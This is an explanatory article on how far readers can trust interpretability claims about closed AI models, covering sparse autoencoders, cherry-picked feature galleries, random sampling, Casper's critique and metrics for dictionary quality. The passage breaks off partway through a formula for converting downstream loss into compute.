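# Selective Reporting and Disclosure Standards for Interpretability Claims about Proprietary AI Models

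## What an interpretability paper on a closed model contains, and what its readers cannot check

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its weights, the numbers set by training, and its activations, the numbers it computes as it reads a text. AI developers such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, do this research on their own commercial systems and publish the results. These systems are closed, meaning that only the developer has the weights and can record the activations. Outsiders get a paper with examples and statistics that its authors selected.

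Selective reporting means publishing the results that came out well and leaving out the rest. It doesn't require dishonesty, since an interpretability team may have to choose a few dozen findings from tens of millions of candidates. Disclosure standards set out what a paper should state about that selection, and about anything else readers cannot check themselves, so that they can still judge its claims.

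### Activations, neurons and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers updates. Every layer reads from and adds to this list, which is called the residual stream. Most layers contain an MLP block, a set of simple units called neurons. The obvious way to interpret the model would be to study one neuron at a time.

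This works badly. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They favour the hypothesis of superposition, in which the network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it represents each concept as a direction, a particular combination of many neurons. The directions would overlap a little, but this would cause little interference because only a few concepts are present in any one stretch of text.

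A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate two-layer network that tries to recover those directions from recorded activations. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a much longer list of values, most of them zero. Each place in the list is a latent. Its decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector by adding up one direction per active latent. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time a production model. In slightly simplified notation, their SAE comes down to three equations. Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation vector, $F$ the number of latents, $\mathbf{e}_i$ the encoder weights of latent $i$, $\mathbf{d}_i$ its decoder direction, and $b_i$ and $\mathbf{c}$ are biases:

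$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}(\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{c} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\, \mathbf{d}_i$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{average over } \mathbf{x} \text{ of } \Big( \lVert \hat{\mathbf{x}} - \mathbf{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} \lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert\, f_i(\mathbf{x}) \Big)$$

For each latent, the encoder takes a weighted sum of the activations, adds a bias, and applies ReLU, which replaces negative results with zero. The SAE is trained to minimize the loss $\mathcal{L}$, which is the squared reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty that increases in proportion to the strength of each active latent. The researchers choose $\lambda$, the weight of this penalty. The penalty also multiplies each latent's strength by the length of its decoder direction, because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty just by making activations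 tiny and directions long.

A toy example shows the trade-off. Suppose the activation is $\mathbf{x} = (3, 4)$, the decoder bias is zero, and $\lambda = 1$. The dictionary has four latents, and each latent's encoder direction equals its decoder direction and has length 1.

| Latent | Direction | Direction · **x** | Encoder bias | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 3 | −5 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 4 | −5 | 0 |
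| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | −0.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | (−1, 0) | −3 | −0.5 | 0 |

Only latent 3 is active. The reconstruction is 4.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.7, 3.6), which misses by (0.3, 0.4), so the squared error is 0.25. Adding the penalty of 4.5 gives a loss of 4.75. Latents 1 and 2 could reconstruct the vector exactly, at strengths 3 and 4, but the loss would then be 7. Latent 3 alone could also reconstruct it exactly, at strength 5, but the loss would be 5. The loss is therefore lowest when latent 3's strength is slightly too small. Templeton and colleagues list this effect, called "shrinkage", among their method's limitations and believe it does significant harm.

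Someone has to read the text on which latent 3 activates and propose a meaning for it, such as "bridges", because the arithmetic doesn't supply one. It is safer to call a latent a "feature" only when it has an interpretation, since whether it has one is often in dispute. Anthropic's papers use the word for every unit of the dictionary. The missing 0.25 belongs to no latent, so labelling the latents can't explain it.

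### The other kinds of evidence

Most readers remember the activating text, the highlighted snippets on which a feature activates strongly. Templeton and colleagues show examples from the top 20 inputs for each feature. They took the text from The Pile and Common Crawl, two standard research collections, so it includes none of the chat-format data that Anthropic used to fine-tune Claude.

Automated scores measure how well a label matches that text. In the same paper, Claude 3 Opus, a sibling model, graded passages from 0 (the feature is irrelevant to the context) to 3 (it cleanly identifies the activating text). In another version of the test, the grading model sees only an explanation and predicts how strongly the feature will activate on held-out text.

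Steering means fixing a latent at an artificial value while the model runs. When the researchers held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum observed activation, Claude 3 Sonnet started to identify itself as the bridge.

An attribution graph shows, for one prompt, which latents influenced which others and the output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds these graphs using a cross-layer transcoder, a sparse dictionary trained to imitate what the MLP blocks compute. Error nodes stand for whatever the dictionary failed to capture. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so researchers publish a pruned graph, usually with latents they have grouped by hand.

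### One result, from experiment to publication

The Golden Gate Bridge feature is latent 31,164,353 in the largest of three dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic made choices at each of the five stages that led to the feature's publication.

**Training the dictionaries.** The team chose the model, the layer, the training text, $\lambda$ and the dictionary sizes. They worked on the residual stream halfway through the model, partly because this took less compute and partly because they expected to find abstract concepts there. They also mention preliminary results, which readers cannot check, suggesting that dictionaries trained on earlier and later layers can reveal intermediate steps in other computations.

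The largest dictionary has about 34 million latents, far too many to inspect, so the researchers searched mainly by writing a prompt about a concept and seeing which latents responded most strongly at a chosen token. For "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the top five were the now famous Golden Gate Bridge feature, one for the word "bridge" in several languages, one for phrases containing "Golden Gate", one for the names of particular bridges, and one for landmarks such as Machu Picchu. This search was sensible, but it turns up what somebody thought to look for. The researchers also need not report a latent that came up but made no sense to anybody.

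The bridge feature is one of four that open the paper's discussion of interpretability. Templeton and colleagues state that they chose these four for their straightforward interpretations and did not mean them to represent the whole dictionary. This disclosure is useful, but it omits how many candidates they considered and dropped.

**Testing.** Claude 3 Opus graded roughly 1,000 activations of each of the four features, and the researchers also used the features for steering. They wrote the grading rubric, chose the steering strengths, and decided which steering outputs to print. They typically tried strengths between −10 and 10 times a feature's maximum, because the amount needed to get "interesting behavior" varied. It was harder to measure whether the bridge feature responds *whenever* the bridge comes up. As a basic check, they used the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article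 in various languages, and the bridge feature was the most active one on every example they show.

Anthropic left out the size of the model, removed the units from certain plots and used a simplified tokenizer, citing safety and competition. In addition to the snippets it chose to show, it linked each feature to a larger, randomly sampled set of that feature's activations.

A reader can redo all five stages with an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Ameisen and colleagues estimate how long it takes to train a cross-layer transcoder on Gemma 2, Google's open-weight family, using one Nvidia H100 chip. A transcoder with 2 million latents takes about 210 hours for the 2-billion-parameter model, and one with 5 million latents takes about 3,844 hours for the 9-billion-parameter model. A university group could manage that. Outsiders cannot do the same for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the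 closed model in the same research, however much compute they have, because the transcoder has to learn from activations that only Anthropic can record. Ameisen and colleagues share implementation guidance, their pruning method and the code for their graph viewer, which help others test the method on other models but do not let them check the claims about Haiku.

Readers of a paper on an open-weights model also cannot see what the authors tried and abandoned. This matters much less than it does for a closed model, because a sceptic can draw a new random sample of latents or test a prompt the authors never thought of.

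### Four kinds of claim

How much harm selective reporting does depends on the kind of claim, and interpretability papers make at least four kinds, sometimes within a page of each other.

One good example is enough to show that some interpretable features exist, and it doesn't matter much how many failures came before it. But that example needs hard testing. Bricken and colleagues call their studies of individual features an existence proof and say openly that they "cherry-picked" features that were easier to analyse. Their best case is a feature for Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those on which its activation exceeds 5. They also looked for a single neuron that did the same job and found none. Five convincing snippets would be much weaker evidence, because a search through millions of latents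 will find some that look good on five snippets.

The claim that most features are interpretable needs a random sample, a stated sampling frame (including whether latents that never activate count), a pass mark fixed in advance, and the share that passed. Hand-picked examples don't support it, however many there are. Templeton and colleagues compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons and found the features significantly more interpretable on average. This is evidence for the comparison, but the same result could also occur if most features were obscure and nearly all neurons were worse.

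The claim that a dictionary captures most of a model's computation needs more support than readable latents, because the dictionary could miss a part that matters to the computation. The evidence has to include the reconstruction error and the downstream loss, which measures how well the model predicts text when it runs on the reconstructions instead of its own activations. Bricken and colleagues make capturing most of the computation one of their three conditions for a useful decomposition, alongside being able to interpret when each feature is active and what effect it has. Good results on both measures would not quite settle the claim, because, as Ameisen and colleagues point out, a transcoder with zero error on its training text might have learned a different function from the model's own, and so fail on unfamiliar input. Templeton and colleagues also think it quite likely that they are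 orders of magnitude short of finding all the features in Claude 3 Sonnet.

Activating text cannot show that a feature causes a behaviour, however much of it there is. As Templeton and colleagues note, a feature could in principle respond consistently to something "and then have no function". Testing for causation requires changing the latent and comparing the effect on the output with that of an equally large change in some other direction. In the bridge experiment, pushing the latent far outside its normal range made the model talk about the bridge. This does not show whether the latent shapes ordinary answers at the strengths it reaches unaided. Switching it off on prompts where it is naturally active tests that more directly.

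Alarming labels make it easiest to mistake a claim that a feature exists for a claim that it causes behavior. Templeton and colleagues found features for deception and power-seeking, and they warn readers not to infer too much, since knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. "The model contains a deception feature" is an existence claim, and alone it doesn't show how often the model deceives anyone.

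### Where the papers appeared, and who reviewed them

Anthropic released all three papers on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a website for its interpretability team's work. The suggested citations for the 2024 and 2025 papers put the site's name in the journal field and list no journal or conference that refereed the work. Much of the research on closed models has also appeared on developers' own sites.

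Both papers were reviewed informally. Ameisen and colleagues thank 35 people for comments on an early version of the manuscript, including Yoshua Bengio, Yonatan Belinkov and Neel Nanda, none of whom works at Anthropic. The 2024 paper's acknowledgments list five reviewers of the draft, at least one of whom, Stuart Ritchie, was on Anthropic's communications team. Comments from experts like Bengio and Nanda are valuable, perhaps more so than an average conference review. But the authors choose these readers, the comments stay private, and none of the readers can hold up publication. Ameisen and colleagues also do not mention giving reviewers access to the model.

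Templeton and colleagues posted their paper on the site on May 21, 2024, but it reached arXiv, the preprint server where most machine-learning papers appear, only in May 2026. Posting it there made the paper easier to find and cite, but arXiv screens submissions without refereeing them, so this added no check on the paper's claims. Templeton and colleagues added an abstract to the arXiv version, and at the end of it they acknowledge that they have no rigorous way to evaluate whether their features faithfully capture the model's computations.

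Formal peer review would help less here than it does elsewhere. A referee can usefully ask for a missing baseline or a random sample, but unless the developer grants access to the model, the referee has only the same document as other readers.

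## Check how the featured examples were chosen

Featured examples may be a gallery, which the authors picked because the examples were good, or a sample, which was drawn at random from a stated list called the sampling frame. The two can look identical on the page because both show labels with a few highlighted snippets underneath, so readers depend on the authors to say how they chose the examples.

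### What fifty good examples show

The largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet has 33,554,432 latents. About 65% of them were dead, meaning that they never activated on a test sample of 10 million tokens. That leaves roughly 11.7 million live ones:

$$33{,}554{,}432 \times 0.35 \approx 11{,}744{,}000$$

If only one live latent in 10,000 had a clean interpretation, most people would call the dictionary a failure. It would still contain more than 1,100 clean latents, enough to fill more than twenty pages with fifty examples each.

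Fifty good examples therefore show only that at least 50 of the 11.7 million live latents are good, or about 4 in a million. The true rate could be anywhere from that to 100%. Printing more examples barely helps, because it would take over 117,000 of them to establish a rate of even 1%.

Researchers could find fifty clean latents even if they were that rare. If they opened latents at random, they would need to look at about 500,000. But Templeton and colleagues used prompt searches, and they had labels written by a language model to show them at a glance what each latent might represent. A search like that can turn up rare clean latents without anyone reading through the bad ones. Readers can't judge how impressive a gallery is without knowing how hard the researchers searched, and the gallery doesn't show that.

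### What a random sample adds

Now suppose that the authors draw 50 live latents at random, judge them against a standard they wrote down beforehand, and find 40 interpretable. The best estimate of the rate is 80%. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of rates that fit this result reasonably well; if people repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. One standard formula is the Wilson interval:

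$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the share that passed, $n$ is the sample size, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With $\hat p = 0.8$ and $n = 50$, the interval is 0.779 ± 0.109, or about 67% to 89%. In this dictionary, that would mean between 7.9 and 10.4 million interpretable latents.

| Latents sampled | Judged interpretable | 95% interval |
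|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 67% to 89% |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |
| 500 | 400 | 76% to 83% |
| 50 | 0 | 0% to 7% |

The size of the dictionary doesn't appear in the formula, so fifty random latents are about as informative about 11.7 million as they would be about 50,000. They are also much better than a gallery for distinguishing between rates. A result of exactly 40 out of 50 is about 15,000 times more likely if the true rate is 80% than if it is 50%, whereas a team with a good search tool could fill a gallery of fifty at either rate.

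The last row of the table shows that random samples are bad at detecting rare features. If none of the 50 latents passed, the true rate could still be several percent, which would mean hundreds of thousands of interpretable latents. To show that a rare kind of feature exists, it makes more sense to search for it.

The interval also accounts only for sampling error. If the judges are too lenient, a larger sample will narrow the interval without correcting that bias. The percentage also depends on which latents are counted. In this dictionary, 80% of the live latents is only 28% of all latents, so "80% of features are interpretable" could badly mislead readers if the authors didn't mention that they had left out the dead ones.

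The team also has to draw the sample only once. If the true pass rate is 70%, a single sample of 50 has about an 8% chance of producing 40 or more passes. A team that drew five separate samples and published only the best would have about a 34% chance of reporting that result, and readers couldn't tell from the published page that it had drawn more than one.

### How Templeton and colleagues chose theirs

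Templeton and colleagues are fairly open about their selection. They acknowledge that the four opening features are not representative and explain that straightforward interpretations made the automated grading more reliable. They leave "strong claims (such as most features being interpretable)" for later.

The later section does use random samples. The researchers ran an automated comparison of 100 features with 100 neurons, and also inspected 50 of each by hand. They found that the neurons typically activated in several unrelated contexts, but their discussion doesn't include the number of features that passed. They could have reported that number without inspecting anything further, and it would have let readers estimate the pass rate to within about 13 percentage points either way.

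The researchers found most of the other features in the paper through searches, some more elaborate than a single prompt. They often looked for features active on every prompt in one set and inactive on a contrasting set, and sometimes had Claude write the prompts. In one case they trained a simple classifier on examples of secure and vulnerable code to find the features that best distinguished the two.

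One of these searches shows how much a stated rule can help. The researchers asked Claude 3 Sonnet four questions about itself, such as "What is it like to be you?", and looked for the features that responded most strongly, leaving out any that also responded to a question about the weather. Their summary mentions robots, destructive AI, consciousness, entrapment and ghosts, but they also print a list of twelve features, which includes ones for quotation marks, negation, first-person pronouns and employees doing service work. Readers can therefore see that the results were mixed, and that the weather question would tend to remove features for ordinary conversation, leaving the stranger ones more prominent. If the researchers had shown only the ghost and robot features, the examples would still have been real, but the results would have looked much more alarming.

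Other disclosures are vaguer. Templeton and colleagues gave the model an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, then switched off features one at a time to see which mattered for the answer "Sacramento" rather than "Albany". The five most important were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, which look much like the steps a person would go through. The researchers call this "a somewhat cherry-picked example". When they replaced "Albany" with other comparison answers, they sometimes got features loosely related to trivia or geography, and some other prompts revealed no interesting intermediate steps. It is good that they admit this, but they don't say how many prompts they tried, so a reader cannot tell whether examples this clean occur one time in three or one in a hundred.

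The examples shown for each feature were also selected. The printed snippets all come from the 20 texts that activate a feature most strongly, where its meaning is usually clearest. The bridge feature, for instance, also appears to respond weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. To cover weaker activations, the researchers divided the range from zero to the maximum into equal bands and sampled texts at random from each, but they picked the images by hand.

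Even a perfect random sample of latents would come from one dictionary, trained on one layer of one model. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) argues that interpretability researchers usually want to make general claims but have no clear account of what a representative sample of language models would be. Trott studied attention heads, which move information between tokens, in small open-weight Pythia models of four sizes, with nine training runs per size that differed only in random seed. Heads that attend to the previous token appeared at about the same point in training across runs and sizes, after roughly 2 billion tokens, but their position in the network varied much more. Trott could discover which aspects of the finding carried over to other models only because many comparable models were available. Templeton and colleagues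 list as a key result that "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models", but the only large model they studied was Claude 3 Sonnet.

### Stephen Casper's criticism, and the replies

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, had tried to pin down in advance what a strong paper would contain. On May 5, 2024, sixteen days before Anthropic released the work on Claude 3 Sonnet, he published ten predictions about its next sparse autoencoder paper, with a probability for each. On the day the paper came out he counted three as met:

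- People would look at the text that activates latents and judge whether it seemed coherent (99%).
- The paper would include "streetlight" edits, changes to the model's behaviour that the researchers chose because they were easy to demonstrate (95%).
- There would be a cherry-picked proof of concept for some useful type of task (80%).

The seven he counted as unmet were mostly about beating other methods. They included finding and removing a harmful behaviour competitively (25%) and fine-tuning a model through its dictionary in a way that beat standard techniques (20%). The creator of the Manifold market *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* agreed that three had been met.

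Casper then scored the paper. A prediction with probability $p$ earned $1 - p$ points if it came true and lost $p$ points if it didn't. The three successes earned 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.26 points, and the seven failures lost 1.00 in total, so the paper's total was −0.74.

This number sounds worse than it is. If Casper's probabilities were right, the score would average zero over many such papers, but the most likely single outcome was that everything he rated above 50% would come true and nothing else would, which is what happened. If the predictions were independent, his probabilities implied about a one in three chance that all seven of the unlikely ones would fail. The paper therefore did about as well as he expected, so his case has to rest on his specific complaints.

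Casper praised the paper's "brilliant experiments" but said that it relied on illustrative demonstrations and "cherry-picked proofs of concept". He thought these were useful for science but did not show that sparse autoencoders could compete with existing methods for diagnosing and fixing models. He also objected that Anthropic made overgeneralized claims, left out earlier work on interpretability illusions (where the activating text suggests a meaning that doesn't hold elsewhere), avoided peer review, and promoted its results heavily. He had begun to worry that "safety washing", meaning research that mainly serves to make a company look responsible, might explain Anthropic's approach better than practical safety work.

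Several people pushed back online. One said it was important to learn whether the method worked on large models at all, since one could have argued beforehand that it would do better or worse there. Independent researchers could run some of the other experiments Casper wanted, but not that one. This reply successfully defends the paper's main aim, which was to show that interpretable features could be found in a production model, a new result in 2024.

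Casper also thought that Anthropic's publicity had contributed to a policy memo in which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that recent advances had solved the "black box" problem. Commenters replied that Anthropic had never claimed this, and that Templeton and colleagues openly doubt whether their training objective captures what they really care about. Casper agreed that these points were basically fair, but still thought it somewhat reasonable to ask researchers to write defensively, so that others can't easily misuse their claims. He recognized that this has drawbacks and might not be worth it.

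A third commenter asked why the steering experiments didn't count as a practical task. Casper answered that a fair test would start with a list of edits fixed in advance and compare the dictionary with other ways of making them. He said the paper had no such baseline, which is slightly too strong. For a few case studies, Templeton and colleagues built steering directions from the same handful of examples they had used to find a feature, and in most cases these directions failed to change the model's behaviour as intended. But they chose the case studies themselves and acknowledge that they did not rigorously compare their features with other steering methods.

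So Casper's criticism is strong against anyone who uses the gallery to argue that the features are typical or that the method is useful, but it does little to weaken the claim that such features exist. The Manifold market on whether at least eight of the ten accomplishments would be public within a year, for a model about as good as Claude 3 Sonnet, resolved to "no". That fits Casper's view that the harder tests were still to come, though a small market resolved by one person is weak evidence.

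### Why selection is hard to detect afterwards

In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) investigated whether readers can spot selective reporting from the published examples alone. They studied a different kind of explanation, the counterfactual, which tells someone what would have to change for a model to reach a different decision about them. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it would have approved their loan if their income had been higher. There are usually many valid counterfactuals, so the bank could mention income and not disclose that changing the applicant's gender would also have led to approval.

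Hinns and colleagues call an explanation cherry-picked when it is not the top-ranked one under the provider's real ranking rule, such as preferring explanations that change the fewest attributes. They trained random forests, a common type of classifier, on Adult, a standard dataset of personal records, and generated explanations with DiCE. In this setup, DiCE swaps in values from other people's records at random until the decision flips. It could change any attribute in the ordinary runs, but in the restricted runs, which imitated cherry-picking, it could not change sensitive ones such as sex or marital status. The restricted explanations could therefore never reveal that the model relied on those attributes.

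They varied the random seeds for the model and for DiCE, which gave 100 matched pairs of runs, each averaged over the same 500 people. In 25 of the pairs, the restricted run needed fewer changes to flip a decision than the unrestricted run, although a restricted search might be expected to need more. DiCE stops at the first change that works, so a narrower search can sometimes avoid unnecessary edits. The results for two other quality measures, how close the explanation stays to the original record and how realistic it is, also depended heavily on the seed, so a cherry-picked set of explanations could fall well within the normal range of honest ones.

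Full access to the code and seeds helps an auditor detect selective reporting but can't rule it out. In one example, the provider claims to minimize the number of changed attributes while secretly avoiding the sensitive ones. An auditor finds nothing wrong in the first ten cases, but eight of the first hundred reveal the avoidance. Even an auditor who reproduces every reported result learns only that the stated procedure could have produced them. The provider may have tried other seeds, settings or ranking rules without disclosing them. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend constraining the procedure in advance, with declared seeds, stated computing budgets and shared standards for each field.

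The basic situation is similar for features, since a dictionary also offers an enormous number of possible results, and researchers can vary the seed, layer, dictionary size and prompts. Readers of a paper on a closed model are also near the lowest level of access that Hinns and colleagues consider, in which an auditor has only the explanations and detection is practically infeasible.

Hinns and colleagues, however, tested only one family of tools on one dataset, with no language models. The hidden aim in their experiment, avoiding sensitive attributes, also had little to do with the quality measures. By contrast, researchers choosing examples for a feature gallery select for clarity itself, so their picks should score better than random latents, and a reader with a random sample for comparison could probably see the gap. But the reader could not see how severe the selection was. On a four-point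 scale like the one Templeton and colleagues used, the best fifty latents out of a thousand and the best fifty out of ten million might all get full marks.

Disclosing how examples were chosen is easier than detecting cherry-picking afterward, and outsiders can partly verify the disclosure even for a closed model. A developer could announce a random seed and a sampling rule before anyone looks at the dictionary, use them to draw a list of latent numbers, and publish what it finds for every latent on the list. Anyone could rerun the draw on a laptop and confirm that the numbers match. This would prevent the developer from quietly swapping a dull latent for a better one, though outsiders would still have to trust it about which latents are dead and what text activates the others.

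### Questions to put to a gallery

Readers need to know how many candidates the researchers examined, because fifty examples out of 60 support a very different conclusion from fifty out of 60,000. The count should include latents the researchers dismissed after a glance at the label and, for experiments like the Kobe Bryant one, the prompts they tried.

Templeton and colleagues usefully name the eight people who found the safety-relevant features. It would also help to know whether the person who judged a label had also proposed it, because someone who has spent a day looking for a pattern can easily see one in twenty snippets.

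The rule for choosing examples should be specific enough for someone else to apply. "The features most active on these four questions and inactive on this one" is much better than "we chose interesting features," especially if the authors also state where they cut off the list and whether they settled on the rule before or after seeing the results.

Authors should report how many latents they discarded and why. Dropping ten because they duplicated others is harmless, but dropping ten thousand because nobody could make sense of them would be a finding in its own right. If nobody kept count, the authors should say so, and readers should then treat the gallery as evidence that such features exist, not of how common they are.

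## Check how much of the model the dictionary captures

A dictionary can have readable latents without capturing most of what a model does. Six statistics help a reviewer check how much it captures: dictionary size, the share of dead latents, L0, variance explained, downstream loss, and coverage of known concepts. Anyone with access to the model can compute them. A poor dictionary can look good on any one of them, so a paper needs to report all six.

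Two papers from 2024 give many of these figures for closed models. Templeton and colleagues studied Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues studied OpenAI's GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. Both companies have since released several generations of newer models, and the figures may not apply to them.

### Dictionary size and dead latents

Dictionary size, the number of latents $F$, limits how many different things a dictionary can represent. But it isn't a count of concepts, because a larger dictionary often splits an old concept into several features. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in the smallest Claude dictionary, two corresponding features in the middle one, and eleven in the largest. The two larger dictionaries also had a group of earthquake features in the same neighbourhood, where the smallest had nothing similar.

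Many latents may also do nothing. The dead share is

$$\text{dead share} = \frac{\text{latents that never activate on a sample of } N \text{ tokens}}{F}$$

Both teams used a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Dictionary | Latents | Dead | Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, smallest | 1,048,576 | about 2% | 1.0 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, middle | 4,194,304 | about 35% | 2.7 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, largest | 33,554,432 | about 65% | 11.7 million |
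| GPT-4 | about 16 million | 7% | about 15 million |

The largest Claude dictionary has 32 times as many latents as the smallest, but only about 11 times as many live ones. OpenAI's dictionary is half the size of Anthropic's largest but has more live latents.

Gao and colleagues credit two changes to the training method. They started each latent with its encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction, and they added a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss. Without such measures, up to 90% of the latents died on GPT-2 small, an old open-weight model. A high share of dead latents may therefore reflect the training method more than a shortage of concepts in the model. Templeton and colleagues also expected that better training could reduce their share of dead latents.

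The dead share also depends on how much text the researchers test. If a latent activates on a fraction $p$ of tokens, and these activations are independent, the chance of seeing none in $N$ tokens is

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$$

A latent that activates once in 20 million tokens has about a 61% chance of looking dead in a sample of 10 million tokens, and almost no chance in a sample of a billion. A developer could therefore lower the share of dead latents by testing on more text, without retraining, so the share is not much use unless the paper also gives the sample size.

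A low share of dead latents is weak evidence of a dictionary's quality. A latent counts as live if it activates even once in 10 million tokens, and the extra loss term can make idle latents activate even if they don't represent anything meaningful.

### L0 and variance explained

L0 is the average number of latents active on one token. Over $T$ tokens,

$$L_0 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(\text{number of latents } i \text{ with } f_i(\mathbf{x}_t) > 0\big)$$

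Variance explained compares the reconstruction error with the error from always guessing the average activation, $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$:

$$\text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t \lVert \mathbf{x}_t - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_t \rVert^2}{\sum_t \lVert \mathbf{x}_t - \bar{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2}$$

For all three Claude dictionaries, Templeton and colleagues report an L0 below 300 and at least 65% of variance explained. The largest dictionary is very sparse, with fewer than 0.003% of its live latents active on a typical token, but it leaves up to 35% of the variance unexplained. Because the paper gives the same two bounds for all three dictionaries, a reader can't tell how much the extra 32 million latents improved the reconstruction.

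The two statistics need to appear together because it is easy to improve either at the other's expense. Gao and colleagues measured this trade-off. Their dictionaries keep only the $k$ strongest latents on each token, so the researchers choose L0 directly. They trained many dictionaries on GPT-4 and fitted a formula for the unexplained share of the variance, given $n$ latents of which $k$ are active:

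$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042 \ln k \ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085 \ln k}$$

With 131,072 latents and $k = 32$, the unexplained fraction of the variance is 0.42, so the dictionary explains about 58%. Raising $k$ to 256 increases this to about 70% without adding latents. A developer could raise $k$ to report a better variance figure, but explanations would then involve eight times as many latents per token.

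The last term of the formula doesn't contain $n$. At $k = 32$ it equals about 0.20, which implies that about a fifth of the variance would stay unexplained however large the dictionary became. Gao and colleagues didn't expect this floor and don't fully understand it. They suggest that activations may contain some unstructured noise, which a dictionary learns extremely slowly. If they are right, part of the variance that any dictionary misses may not matter to the model, but nobody can tell how much from the variance figure alone.

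A dictionary can score well on both statistics and still not be useful. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single active latent, by having a separate latent for every possible activation. It would have an L0 of 1 and explain 100% of the variance, but it would be a lookup table with no structure to interpret. Researchers have also found, using synthetic data whose true features are known, that a dictionary can reconstruct well but miss most of those features.

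At the other extreme, reconstruction becomes trivial as L0 approaches the number of dimensions in the residual stream. When Gao and colleagues let 512 latents be active at a time in GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, many latents fired on a large share of tokens and were noticeably harder to interpret. An L0 of 300 would be 39% of that model's width, but only 3% of the width of a model with 10,000 dimensions. Anthropic withheld the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, so readers can't calculate the exact percentage for it. But Sonnet is surely much wider than GPT-2 small, so 300 is probably low enough.

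A deeper problem is that variance explained weights each part of an activation by how much it varies, regardless of how much it affects the output. Suppose an activation has two independent parts. One has a variance of 100 and hardly affects the output. The other has a variance of 1 and determines whether the model answers yes or no. A dictionary that captures only the first part explains 100/101, or about 99%, of the variance but misses the part that determines the answer.

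A dictionary can reconstruct a real model's activations with a small relative error and still damage its predictions. At most layers of GPT-2 small, the activation on the first token of a passage is more than ten times as large as on later tokens. Gao and colleagues found that their dictionaries reconstructed this large activation with an unusually small relative error, yet substituting the reconstruction harmed the model's predictions significantly more there than on later tokens. They also found that the relative error improved in the last two layers, where the damage to predictions remained severe.

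The result also depends on the text researchers use for the measurement. Tokens later in a passage are harder to reconstruct, and Gao and colleagues used passages of only 64 tokens in all their experiments, far shorter than the text GPT-4's users often gave it. Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries on text with no chat-format data. If they measured the 65% on similar text, it may not hold for ordinary conversations with Claude.

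### Downstream loss

Downstream loss tests more directly whether the dictionary preserves the information the model uses. The researchers replace one layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction, run the remaining layers as usual, and measure the next-token prediction loss. For each token, this loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so lower is better.

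A raw loss is hard to judge, so many papers convert it into "loss recovered". This places the result on a scale from zeroing the layer's activation (0%) to leaving the model alone (100%):

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zeroed}} - L_{\text{reconstruction}}}{L_{\text{zeroed}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

Suppose the original loss is 2.0, the loss with the layer zeroed is 12.0, and the loss with the reconstruction is 2.3. Then

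$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{12.0 - 2.3}{12.0 - 2.0} = 97\%$$

The baseline for that score is so weak that almost any reconstruction looks good. Zeroing the residual stream erases everything the earlier layers have computed. A model that guessed uniformly among 100,000 tokens would have a loss of about 11.5, so the zeroed model does worse than blind guessing. A reconstruction that raised the loss from 2.0 to 3.0 would still score 90%, even though the typical probability of the correct token would fall from 14% to 5%.

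Gao and colleagues make this objection and propose a different scale, the amount of pretraining compute needed to train a model with the same loss. Pretraining is the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Developers usually know how loss falls with compute, because they train smaller models of the same design first.

An invented curve shows how the conversion works. Let $C$ be a model's pretraining compute as a share of the original model's, and suppose that loss follows

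$$L(C) = 1.5 + 0.5\,C^{-\alpha}$$

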